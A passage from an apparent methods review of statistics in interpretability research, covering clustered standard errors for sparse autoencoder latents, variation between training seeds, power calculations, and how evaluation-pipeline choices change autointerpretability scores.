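| Seeds per recipe | Latents per SAE | Standard error, latents treated as independent | Ratio | Correct standard error | Ratio |
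|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.0052 | 2.3 | 0.0097 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 0.0016 | 7.3 | 0.0083 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 300 | 0.0052 | 2.3 | 0.0068 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.0028 | 4.2 | 0.0053 | 2.3 |

If an analysis wrongly treats latents as independent, scoring ten times as many makes the evidence look overwhelming, even though the result of the correct analysis barely changes. Even if the judge scored every latent in very large dictionaries, variation between seeds would keep the standard error at 0.0082. Spreading the same 3,000 latents over ten SAEs instead of three reduces the standard error more than scoring 30,000 latents from three.

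The wrong analysis also produces more false positives as the number of latents grows. If the two recipes were equally good, its false positive rate would be about 29% with 1,000 latents per SAE and about 70% with 10,000.

This happens even though latents from the same SAE are barely correlated. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of total variance that lies between SAEs, here 0.0001 / 0.0401, or 0.0025. Correlation within groups multiplies the variance of an average by 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of observations per group. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives this standard formula. With n = 1,000, the variance grows by a factor of about 3.5, so the 3,000 latents carry as much information as about 860 independent ones.

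A standard deviation of 0.20 per latent may be too high. When Chanin re-scored one SAE five times, drawing new latents each time, the autointerpretability score had a standard deviation of 0.004. With 1,000 latents per run, this implies a standard deviation of about 0.13 per latent. At that value, the wrong analysis would give a ratio of 3.6 and the right one 1.4, so the error would be worse.

### Clustered standard errors and the cluster bootstrap

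The simplest correct analysis averages over the latents within each SAE, then compares one method's three averages with the other's three. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) recommends starting this way. In its example, a student simulates a million data packets in a single run and claims a million observations, but has only "one experimental unit, observed a million times". A mixed-effects model, which estimates the variance at each level separately, is a more elaborate alternative.

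Clustered standard errors keep the individual observations and correct for dependence within clusters, which are groups of related observations such as the latents of one SAE or the questions about one passage. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) starts with the ordinary squared standard error and adds a correction. The correction multiplies the two observations' deviations from the overall mean for every ordered pair of different observations in the same cluster, sums these products, and divides by n², where n is now the total number of observations. If observations in a cluster tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the standard error barely changes. If they are identical, each cluster counts as one observation.

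The correction for clustering varies widely in size. Miller found that correcting for clustering multiplied the standard error by 3.05 on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. The factor was 1.88 on MGSM, which translates each maths problem into several languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

The cluster bootstrap gives a similar result by simulation. The analyst randomly draws as many whole clusters as the original data contains, with replacement, and recomputes the difference between methods. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes this procedure.

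Correcting for dependence between observations sometimes leaves a finding intact and sometimes removes it. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) ranked four language models on research proposals, using 1,200 comparisons in 200 groups that each shared the same background papers. Resampling groups instead of comparisons widened the intervals by 11% to 27%, but the ranking stayed the same in all 10,000 repetitions. In *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026), a paper on scoring rules for classifiers, the differences were significant in the planned test but not after the correction. The planned test counted 90 pairs of results as independent, although many were two readings of the same trained model, and so overstated the effective sample size about tenfold. Specifying the test in advance prevented the researchers from choosing a favourable analysis afterwards, but it didn't make the observations independent.

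Both methods are unreliable when there are few clusters. With three SAEs, a bootstrap can draw only ten distinct combinations, and one draw in nine consists of the same SAE three times. On average, the bootstrap estimates the variance at two-thirds of its true size. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters for clustered standard errors, and false-positive rates of 8% to 12% instead of 5% when the clusters are 11 to 20 language models. With only a few seeds, a t-test on the SAE averages is safer because its critical value increases as the number of SAEs falls.

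### Crossed units

Two sets of units are crossed when every member of one is combined with every member of the other, as when an evaluator scores every SAE on the same 113 datasets. The evaluator can then subtract one method's score from the other's on each dataset, which cancels differences in difficulty between datasets. By Miller's formula, if the two methods' scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing them halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third, which does not follow from the formula.) But pairing on datasets doesn't remove the variation between training seeds.

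Crossing also makes it harder to count observations, because two results can share a unit in more than one way. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested whether a tool built in one language model works in another. The tools included a refusal direction, a steering vector that makes a model refuse requests, and a correctness direction, which scores possible answers to a question. They fitted a linear map from the first model's activations to the second's and used it to transfer each tool. They then measured recovery, the transferred tool's effect as a share of the effect of the second model's own tool.

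Eleven models give 110 ordered pairs, but each model appears in 20 of them. Armstrong and colleagues therefore resampled models and weighted each pair by how often its two models came up. For comparison, they also resampled the pairs as if they were independent. These are the results for maps fitted on ordinary questions, with ARC being a set of multiple-choice science questions:

| Tool | Average recovery | 95% interval, resampling pairs | 95% interval, resampling models |
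|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction | 54% | 47% to 59% | 37% to 70% |
| Correctness direction on ARC | 16% | 2% to 30% | −23% to 46% |

Across the study, resampling models gave intervals two to three times wider than resampling pairs. This changes the conclusion for ARC, where only the interval from resampling pairs excludes zero. Recovery of the refusal direction depended mostly on the receiving model, with averages ranging from 12% for one to 81% for another, so the ten pairs that share a receiving model largely repeat the same information. Even the wider intervals may be somewhat too narrow, because there are only eleven models to resample.

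### When one released artefact is enough

Training seeds are irrelevant to an artefact claim comparing two released SAEs, which nobody will ever train again. Hurlbert gives a close parallel, in which an ecologist studies how fast leaves decay in a lake by placing eight bags of leaves at one spot 1 metre deep and eight at one spot 10 metres deep. A significance test on these bags can legitimately compare the two spots, but it can't show that depth affects decay, because two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much.

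An artefact claim can likewise treat latents as the observations. With 10,000 latents from each of two released SAEs, a gap of 0.012 is 4.2 times its standard error of 0.0028, and scoring more latents makes the result more precise. *GYROval* cites a principle that supports this. Whether to cluster depends on how the researcher sampled the units and assigned the treatments, and correlation within groups is not enough to decide it. If the claim is only about these two SAEs, they are not a sample from a larger set.

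The objection fails if the conclusion is about the recipe, because the released SAE may be better even if its recipe is not. With a seed standard deviation of 0.010, two SAEs from the same recipe would differ by more than 0.012 about 40% of the time. Selection makes this worse. If a developer trained five SAEs and released the highest-scoring one, its expected lead over the recipe's average would be 1.16 standard deviations, or 0.012, which is the entire gap.

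Suvorikova and colleagues report intervals for both kinds of claim. They measured how much the dictionaries of their five SAEs differed from each other, and found that the difference was 0.026 larger on stories about families than on stories about animals. The 95% interval for this gap was 0.0228 to 0.0300 when they allowed for the choice of stories and held the five SAEs fixed. It was 0.0159 to 0.0369, nearly three times as wide, when they allowed for training seeds instead. They state that their main intervals apply only to the SAEs they trained.

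A claim about the latents a recipe tends to produce needs a sample of training runs, because a new latent from that recipe would usually come from a new run. A related objection is that latents should be the sample because the hypothesis concerns latents. Lazic, Mellor and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian predictive approach for dealing with pseudoreplication*, note that biologists may resist the correct analysis for a similar reason, for example when they treat pregnant rodents but want to draw conclusions about the offspring.

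Training large SAEs is expensive, and a laboratory may be able to afford only one run of each recipe. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises treating the results of studies with very few language models as a description of the models tested, and this advice also fits SAEs. A paper with one SAE per recipe can accurately report that SAE A scored higher than SAE B, with an interval based on latents, and leave open whether recipe A would score higher again if both SAEs were retrained.

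## Variation between random seeds

Whether recipe A would win again after retraining depends on how much results vary between random seeds for training and evaluation. The training seed fixes an SAE's starting weights and often the order of its training data. The evaluation seed fixes the random choices in scoring a finished SAE, such as which latents the judge describes and which texts are used to train or test a probe.

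Fixing every random seed makes a program use the same pseudo-random numbers, but as Krishnamachari points out, its results can still vary. Graphics processors (GPUs) may add the same numbers in a different order on different machines, which slightly changes the rounding. Training can amplify these differences over thousands of steps. Exact reproducibility is therefore often impractical on GPUs, and Krishnamachari advises researchers to allow for the variation.

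### Scoring the same SAE again

Chanin also re-scored the two Gemma Scope SAEs five times on the other SAEBench metrics. The table gives the results for the SAE with 65,000 latents. The minimum reliable difference is the smallest gap between two SAEs' scores that counts as reliable when each SAE is scored once. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean.

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference | Coefficient of variation |
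|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.2% |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.2% |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.2% |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 | 0.3% |
| Autointerpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.5% |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 1.2% |
| RAVEL cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 2.8% |
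| TPP top-500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 | 2.8% |
| SCR top-10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 | 4.4% |
| SCR top-500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 | 6.2% |
| TPP top-50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 | 23% |

The number of datasets probably explains part of the spread. At k = 1, sparse probing, which uses five datasets, has about nine times the standard deviation of sae-probes, which uses 113, although sae-probes also tunes its probes more carefully. For autointerpretability, having the judge describe the same 1,000 latents each time reduced the standard deviation from 0.004 to 0.002 for this SAE but made no difference for the SAE with 16,000 latents.

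RAVEL's two components, cause and isolation, have standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018 across seeds, but their average has a standard deviation of only 0.001. If the components varied independently, the standard deviation of the average would be about 0.013. A seed that raises one component must therefore lower the other by nearly the same amount. Comparing methods on the average can detect much smaller differences than comparing them on either component.

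### The minimum reliable difference

Suppose a single score has standard deviation σ. The difference between two independent scores then has variance 2σ² and standard deviation σ√2. If the evaluator knew σ exactly, and the two SAEs were equally good, a difference larger than 1.96 × √2 = 2.77 standard deviations would arise by chance one time in twenty. But Chanin had only an estimate, s, from five re-scorings. The multiplier 1.96 therefore becomes 2.776, the matching value of the t-distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, and the threshold is

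t × s × √2 = 2.776 × 1.414 × s ≈ 3.93 s.

If the evaluator scores each SAE S times and compares the averages, the threshold becomes

t × s × √(2/S), with 2S − 2 degrees of freedom.

The paper's printed multiplier is too low for three scores as well as for five.

| Scores per SAE | t | Multiplier of s from the formula | Multiplier printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.776 | 3.93 | 3.93 |
| 3 | 2.776 | 2.27 | 1.6 |
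| 5 | 2.306 | 1.46 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 2.120 | 1.00 | – |

The formula gives the printed 1.6 if 1.96 replaces t, which treats σ as known. A multiplier of 1.0 would require nine scores per SAE. An evaluator who used the printed values would declare a difference between two equally good SAEs about 12% of the time with three scores each and 15% with five, instead of the intended 5%.

Scoring each SAE several times can make smaller gaps reliable. On TPP top-50, for example, the SAE with 16,000 latents averages 0.138 and the one with 65,000 averages 0.094. The gap of 0.044 is nearly half the larger SAE's score, but well below the single-run threshold of 0.083. With five scores for each SAE and the noise of both combined, the threshold falls to about 0.034, so the gap is reliable.

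These thresholds can't be safely applied to other SAEs. With five re-scorings, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. Chanin also says the noise varies by up to about twofold among the four public SAEs tested, but the detailed results show a larger difference. On SCR top-500, the standard deviation was 0.007 for an SAE trained on Llama 3.1 and 0.060 for one trained on GPT-2 small.

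The main limitation of the thresholds is that they cover only scoring noise. A gap of 0.02 on sae-probes is good evidence that two trained SAEs differ on that score, but the gap could come entirely from their training seeds.

### Training the same recipe again

To measure variation between training runs, Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. The variants differed only in whether the program picked one, two, three or four smaller dictionary widths at random at each training step. It trained the latents up to each of these widths to reconstruct the activation on their own. Each of the 12 SAEs had 32,768 latents and trained on 300 million tokens. Researchers typically compare variants this similar when they refine an architecture.

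Each training run contributed nine snapshots (ten according to the main text). Chanin split the variance of each metric into three parts: variance between the averages of the four variants (the signal), variance between snapshots within a run, and variance between training seeds within a variant. The table gives each part as a share of their sum.

| Score | Variant | Snapshot | Training seed |
|---|---|---|---|
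| Explained variance | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Autointerpretability | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| TPP top-10 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| SCR top-10 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.71 |

In a simulation of pure noise, the variant share exceeded 0.20 less than once in a thousand trials, so Chanin took 0.20 as the threshold for a clear signal. Only seven of the 34 metrics reached it. Four are basic measures: explained variance, mean squared error, the cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction, and the share of latents in use. The other three are sae-probes at k = 1, sae-probes at k = 5, and RAVEL disentanglement.

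RAVEL's place on this list is doubtful. The simulation treated all 108 snapshot scores as independent, but the nine snapshots of each run share a training seed, so the run is the experimental unit. If the variants were equally good, the variance between their averages would be about a third of the variance between seeds, because each average covers three runs. For RAVEL disentanglement, it is about 2.9 times that expected value. With 12 runs, the ratio must reach 4.07 to be significant in an F-test, which compares two variances. RAVEL's ranking of the variants also changed from seed to seed, with an average rank correlation of only 0.20. The ratios for sae-probes are about 10 at k = 1 and 8 at k = 5, so those two signals remain significant. The autointerpretability score is borderline.

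For nine of the 34 metrics, each training seed gave a different winner: RAVEL cause, sae-probes at k = 16, sparse probing at k = 1, SCR top-5, top-10 and top-50, and TPP top-10, top-20 and top-100. A researcher who trained each variant once would have reported a different winner on these metrics depending on the seed. As Chanin acknowledges, this count is not evidence that the metrics are unusually bad. If winners were random, the second seed's winner would differ from the first's with probability 3/4 and the third's would differ from both with probability 2/4, so all three would differ 37.5% of the time, or on about 13 of the 34 metrics. Nine metrics had the same winner with every seed, compared with about two expected by chance, but several of those are near-duplicates that measure reconstruction.

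Three seeds per variant give only a rough estimate of each share. The snapshot share also includes real improvement during training, which lowers the variant share for measures such as explained variance. The results also don't show how much training seeds matter when architectures differ greatly. Chanin trained a second set of more varied SAEs for five times as long, but with only one seed each because of the cost.

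### Different seeds, different latents

SAEs trained with different seeds can get similar scores and still contain different latents. Paulo and Belrose (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their starting weights. For an SAE with 131,000 latents trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared between seeds. They found similar disagreement in three language models, and it was worse for TopK SAEs than for ReLU SAEs at the same sparsity. They concluded that an SAE is a useful way to break down activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

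Such percentages depend on what counts as the same latent. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), which builds on Paulo and Belrose's method, matches the latents of two SAEs one-to-one to maximize their total cosine similarity. A pair counts as shared only if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors both produce it, and both similarities exceed 0.7. A looser measure in the same paper requires only that some latent in the other SAE have a decoder similarity above 0.7.

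Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, applied a criterion like the looser one to 96 TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2 from different starting weights. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the SAEs and 10% in at most 5%. Longer training improved stability only up to a point, and about 8% of latents were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

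Gerasimov and colleagues also replied to the more pessimistic reading of seed dependence. When several features lie in the same plane, two SAEs may describe the plane with different sets of directions, so their latents don't match even though both found the plane. They tested this with synthetic data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features had unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Latents for the 80 reappeared with almost every seed, while latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

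In the GPT-2 SAEs, the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable latents also captured most of the variation in another SAE's unstable latents, so the subspace is more stable than the individual latents. Some overlap is unsurprising, however, because the unstable latents spread over roughly 60% of the available dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that they have not shown that every unstable latent arises this way.

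Unstable latents also matter less to the reconstruction. Removing a set of stable latents damaged it much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. This may help explain why explained variance barely changes between seeds even though the dictionary does.

A similarity of 0.7 is still a lenient standard. Li needed a decoder similarity of at least 0.96 and an encoder similarity of at least 0.71 to predict when removing either of two matched latents would have nearly the same effect on an image model. Many latents that "reappear" at 0.7 may therefore have different effects when used to edit the model.

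Comparisons based on individual latents are especially sensitive to this variation. Suppose a paper reports that method A found a latent for deception and method B did not. If each method learns such a latent in half of its runs, a single run of each will produce this result a quarter of the time.

### Random controls and other hardware

Random baselines also depend on a seed. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, looked for the attention heads that let a language model continue a repeated pattern, such as predicting B after "A B … A". Attention heads are components that move information between positions in the text. As a control, Xu switched off an equal number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

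In the model Pythia 1B, accuracy was 4.05% with all heads working and rose to 36.05% when Xu switched off the first random set of heads. With eight other random sets, accuracy averaged 8.02%, with a standard deviation of 8.20 percentage points and a range from 0.65% to 28.30%. Switching off the heads the method identified reduced accuracy to zero. The measured gap between the circuit and its control could therefore have been anywhere from 0.65 to 36 points, depending on which seed chose the control heads. In the two other models tested, the original seed gave a typical result.

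Xu recommends at least five control seeds when the effect is large or has an unexpected sign, and considers one seed enough when the effect is small. But a small effect can also come from an unusual seed, and nobody would check it under this rule. Fixing the number of control seeds in advance avoids this problem.

Changing the hardware can matter as much as changing a seed. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested detectors for interventions that produce the expected answer through a route the model never normally uses. They planted such routes in language models so that they knew what the detectors should find, then measured each detector's AUROC, the same quantity as the test AUC used for probes.

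Liu and Chen reran one GPT-2 configuration on a different GPU with the same code, settings and seed. Among successful interventions, meaning those that produced the expected answer, one detector's AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.51, which is barely better than guessing. The AUROC of their own detector fell from 0.86 to 0.76. The number of cases to detect also fell, from 246 of 1,024 successful interventions to 66 of 853. They attribute these changes to matrix decompositions and optimised interventions that differed between the two GPUs. On a broader test that included unsuccessful interventions, no detector's AUROC changed by more than about 0.05.

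One rerun is enough to show that a fixed seed doesn't make a single result dependable, but not how common such shifts are. Liu and Chen report results only as averages over many configurations. Someone who reruns a published comparison on another machine should expect some variation, and can judge whether the new result agrees with the old one only if the original paper gives the spread between runs.

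### How many seeds are enough

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, met this problem early because their training runs vary so much. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times with identical settings and split the runs into two groups of five. The two groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to choose the number of seeds for a t-test or a bootstrap, and shows that a test's error rates can be wrong when the data violate its assumptions.

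*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier et al., 2021) recommended varying as many sources of randomness as possible, including the choice of training and test data, instead of only the starting weights. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) showed that conclusions based on averages over a few runs could change once the analysis accounted for uncertainty, and recommended reporting confidence intervals.

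The number of seeds needed depends on the size of the true difference compared with the standard deviation between seeds. Call this ratio d. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of seeds per method is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 16 / d².

Here 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power, since a standard normal variable falls below 0.84 in 80% of draws. Detecting a difference of one standard deviation therefore takes about 16 seeds per method (17 using the t-distribution), and detecting half a standard deviation takes about 63. The table shows what a comparison with fewer seeds can detect and the lowest p-values that two exact tests can give.

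| Seeds per method | Power for a difference of 1 SD | Power for 2 SD | Lowest p, unpaired permutation test | Lowest p, paired sign-flip test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 46% | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 29% | 79% | 0.008 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 56% | 99% | 0.00001 | 0.002 |
| 16 | 78% | over 99% | below 0.00001 | 0.00003 |

A permutation test measures how often shuffling the method labels would produce a difference at least as large as the real one. With three seeds per method, there are 20 ways to assign three of the six scores to method A. The most extreme result is that all of A's scores are higher than all of B's, and a two-sided test also counts the reverse. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/20 = 0.10, so the test can't reach 0.05. A t-test on the same six scores can give a lower p-value, but only because it assumes that scores follow a normal distribution, and three runs per method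 are too few to check that.

In the earlier example, two recipes differed by 0.012 in average autointerpretability score. Variation between seeds and between latents together gives one SAE's average a standard deviation of √(0.010² + 0.20²/1000) = 0.0118, so if the true difference is 0.012, d is almost exactly 1. With three seeds per recipe, as in that example, the researcher would miss the difference about five times in six, and would need about 16 seeds per recipe to detect it reliably.

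Chanin's Matryoshka SAEs took about three hours each to train on one H100, a data-centre GPU, so training 16 seeds for each of two recipes would take about 96 GPU-hours, not counting scoring. Many research groups have that much compute. If each SAE takes days to train, 32 runs may be too many, and with fewer seeds the researcher can detect only larger differences.

Re-scoring can replace some of the training. The earlier formula for the variance of a recipe's average applies if scoring variance replaces latent variance and E, the number of scores per SAE, replaces L. For a fixed total compute time, the best E is the square root of (training time / scoring time) × (scoring variance / training variance). If training takes three hours, scoring takes half an hour and the two variances are equal, the best E is √6, or between two and three scores per SAE. If scoring variance is only a tenth of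 training variance, one score per SAE is enough, and the remaining time should go to new training seeds.

These calculations require an estimate of the standard deviation. Krishnamachari suggests running a pilot of about ten seeds, then calculating how many are needed to detect the smallest improvement worth detecting. A pilot of three seeds would give a poor estimate, because the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half to six times the estimate. With ten seeds, the interval narrows to between 0.7 and 1.8 times the estimate. Errors in the estimate matter because the required number of seeds grows with the square of the standard deviation.

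*Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026), a paper from outside interpretability, shows how using few seeds can hide a difference. With five seeds per method, its test found no significant difference in one noisy environment. With 15, the new method did better than each of four baselines, with p below 0.002. A simulation based on the original five seeds suggested that if the baselines' worst results were 1.5 times as bad, the test would detect this 33% of the time with five seeds, 69% with ten and 84% with 15. These figures are rough because the simulation reused the same few results. Adding seeds only after a nonsignificant result raises the false-positive rate, because it gives the researcher a second chance to find a difference, but this is unlikely to explain p-values this small.

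### When to pair runs by seed

Suppose a researcher trains methods A and B with seeds 1 to 5. The researcher can compare the two groups of five scores, or subtract B's score from A's at each seed and test the five differences. If each method's scores have variance σ² across seeds, and the two methods' scores at the same seed have correlation ρ, each difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). Pairing therefore reduces the noise when ρ is positive and increases it when ρ is negative.

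With S seeds, pairing reduces the degrees of freedom from 2S − 2 to S − 1, which raises the critical t value. The paired interval is therefore narrower only if ρ, the correlation between the two methods' scores across seeds, exceeds about 0.58 with three seeds, 0.31 with five and 0.14 with ten.

Using the same seed number for two methods can correlate their scores only if it gives them something in common that affects those scores, such as the same batches of data in the same order or the same test questions. Two SAEs of equal size can also share their starting weights. But if one method has a different dictionary width or draws extra random numbers during training, the same seed may lead to unrelated weights and batches. The researcher can avoid this by using separate seeds for the weights, the data order and the evaluation, and matching each one across the two methods.

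*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of language models trained with random rewards, pairs its training runs by seed and uses the sign-flip test. This test takes the difference at each seed and calculates how often randomly reversing the signs would give a total at least as far from zero as the observed total. It assumes that, if the methods are equivalent, a difference of a given size is equally likely to favour either one. This assumption can be false even when the average difference is zero, for example if method A usually wins by a little but occasionally loses by a lot.

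Researchers have to choose between a paired and an unpaired test before seeing the results, since trying both and reporting the lower p-value raises the false-positive rate. With three seeds, the paired sign-flip test can't give a p-value below 0.25, and it needs at least six seeds to get below 0.05.

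## Choices in the evaluation, and fixing them in advance

If a researcher scores every training run on the same prompts with the same judge, even an average over a hundred runs depends on those prompts and that judge. Another researcher might have chosen different prompts or a different judge for equally good reasons, and found that a different method scored higher.

Statisticians call this freedom analytic flexibility. In interpretability, researchers choose the prompts, the corpus of text that supplies the examples, the judge and the wording of its instructions, and when to stop collecting data. They also choose how to ablate, or switch off, part of a model. They can set an activation to zero, to its average, or to its value on an altered sentence.

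### Why more seeds don't help

Suppose methods A and B are equally good on average across all defensible evaluations, but A's lead varies between evaluations with a standard deviation of 0.008. The standard deviation between training seeds is 0.010, and a researcher trains 16 seeds of each method, so the standard error of the difference is 0.010 × √(2/16) = 0.0035. The researcher tries five evaluations and reports the one that favours A most. The largest of five draws is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so A's expected reported lead is about 0.009, which is 2.6 standard errors and gives a p-value of about 0.01.

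With 100 seeds per method, the same lead would be 6.6 standard errors. The extra seeds make the result look stronger because A really leads in that evaluation, but they can't show that the lead disappears in the others.

A researcher can mislead readers without intending to. Someone who sees method A lose on computer code may sincerely decide that code is a poor test of a language model, even though they would have kept the test if A had won.

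Within one paper, a choice matters only if it affects the two methods differently. A lenient judge that adds 0.05 to both scores leaves the difference unchanged. But it would bias a comparison between A's score in a new paper and B's score in an older paper that used a stricter judge.

### Autointerpretability scores

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much such choices affect autointerpretability scores. They used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and aimed to score about 250 latents in each experiment. An explainer model wrote the descriptions, and a scorer model tested them in four ways:

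- **Simulation.** The scorer predicts how active the latent will be, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The paper describes predictions for every token, but its printed prompt asks for one number per text. That would leave few points for each correlation and may explain some of the instability below.
- **Detection.** The scorer picks out the texts that activate the latent, much as in SAEBench's autointerpretability score.
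- **Fuzzing.** The scorer sees texts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description.
- **Purity.** The scorer rates how clearly each text expresses the described concept. The score is high if the latent is most active on the texts that express it.

The researchers then varied one choice at a time. They tried four corpora (the Pile and C4, both largely web text, plus Wikipedia and GitHub code), five random draws of ten example texts per latent, two explainers, and four wordings of each description (the original and three paraphrases).

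To measure agreement, they used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the same quantity as the ρ in the earlier calculation about clustered latents:

ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within latents).

Here the variance within latents is how much one latent's score changes when the evaluator changes the corpus, the draw, the explainer or the wording. If latents' average scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, and a single latent's scores also have a standard deviation of 0.10 across conditions, the ICC is 0.5. By convention, values below 0.5 are poor and values above 0.75 are good. An estimate slightly below zero means the scores in one condition don't help to predict those in another. Each cell gives the Pythia result first and the Apertus result second.

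| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording a description changed the scores little, except on fuzzing, but the same language model wrote and scored the paraphrases, which may make the effect look smaller than it is. Changing the example texts made the scores of individual latents almost unrepeatable. For one Pythia latent, five draws of example texts led to nearly identical descriptions, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Checking only that the descriptions agreed would not have revealed this variation.

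Van der Ben and colleagues also compared the four pipeline choices with the choice of SAE architecture (BatchTopK, Matryoshka or a standard ReLU SAE). The next table gives the percentage of the variance due to each source, first for Pythia and then for Apertus.

| Source | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 38 / 39 | 60 / 46 | 48 / 29 | 24 / 23 |
| Draw of examples | 50 / 47 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 8 | 63 / 62 |
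| Explainer | 5 / 5 | 11 / 9 | 11 / 6 | 7 / 9 |
| Paraphrase | 4 / 5 | 8 / 13 | 29 / 57 | 7 / 5 |
| Architecture | 2 / 3 | 1 / 15 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |

Together, the pipeline choices accounted for more of the variance than architecture did on every metric and for both models. Architecture's largest share was 15%, for detection on Apertus, slightly more than the explainer's or the paraphrase's share. The paper's main text gives different figures in places, such as 59% instead of 50% for draws on Pythia's simulation score. The stated model also includes differences between latents, but the columns add up to about 100% without them, so the figures are probably percentages of the variance from the five listed sources only.

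This result is a strong reason not to compare scores across papers. On Pythia, the average simulation score for the same SAE was 0.52 with one draw of examples and −0.12 with another. With about 240 latents, the random choice of examples should move the average by only about 0.02, so something shared by all the latents in a draw must also have changed. Average detection scores were much steadier, between 0.61 and 0.63 over the five draws, even though the ICC for individual latents was only 0.18. A low ICC therefore means that a list of the "most interpretable" latents can't be trusted, but an average over many latents can still be fairly stable.

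The evidence is weaker against comparisons within one paper, because both methods share a pipeline and any effect it has equally on both cancels out. The experiments didn't repeat the architecture comparison under each corpus or draw, so they don't measure how often the winner would change.

They do show that the size of the difference depends on the metric. On Pythia, the standard SAE beat the Matryoshka SAE on simulation by 0.44 standard deviations (Cohen's d, based on the variation among latents). It also beat it by 0.10 on purity, but was 0.01 behind on fuzzing. The simulation gap is unlikely to be due to chance for these two SAEs, since d would have a standard error of only about 0.14 even with 100 latents each. But architecture wasn't the only difference between the SAEs. The reported sparsity on Apertus implies that about 4,000 latents of the standard SAE were active at once, compared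 with 160 for BatchTopK.

Van der Ben and colleagues note that a latent that scores well on web text and badly on code may be specific to web text, in which case the change in score is correct. They doubt that this explains all of the changes in score, because agreement was also poor between the Pile and C4, and the ten best latents on one overlapped no more than chance with the ten best on the other. This overlap is a coarse measure, however, because the overlap expected by chance is less than one latent in ten. The corpus also determined which latents could be scored. Of the Pythia latents, 258 were active somewhere in the Pile sample, but only 215 in the Wikipedia sample.

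They recommend that papers report the corpus, the sampling method, the number of draws and the explainer. They also recommend repeating the scoring with several draws to check that the ICC is at least 0.5. For a claim that A beats B, it would be more direct to repeat the whole comparison with each draw and report how much the difference between A and B varies.

### Circuits found with different prompts

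Circuit discovery involves more choices than scoring a latent, and the set of components it outputs can change completely. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) traces this instability from the scores of single connections to the finished circuit.

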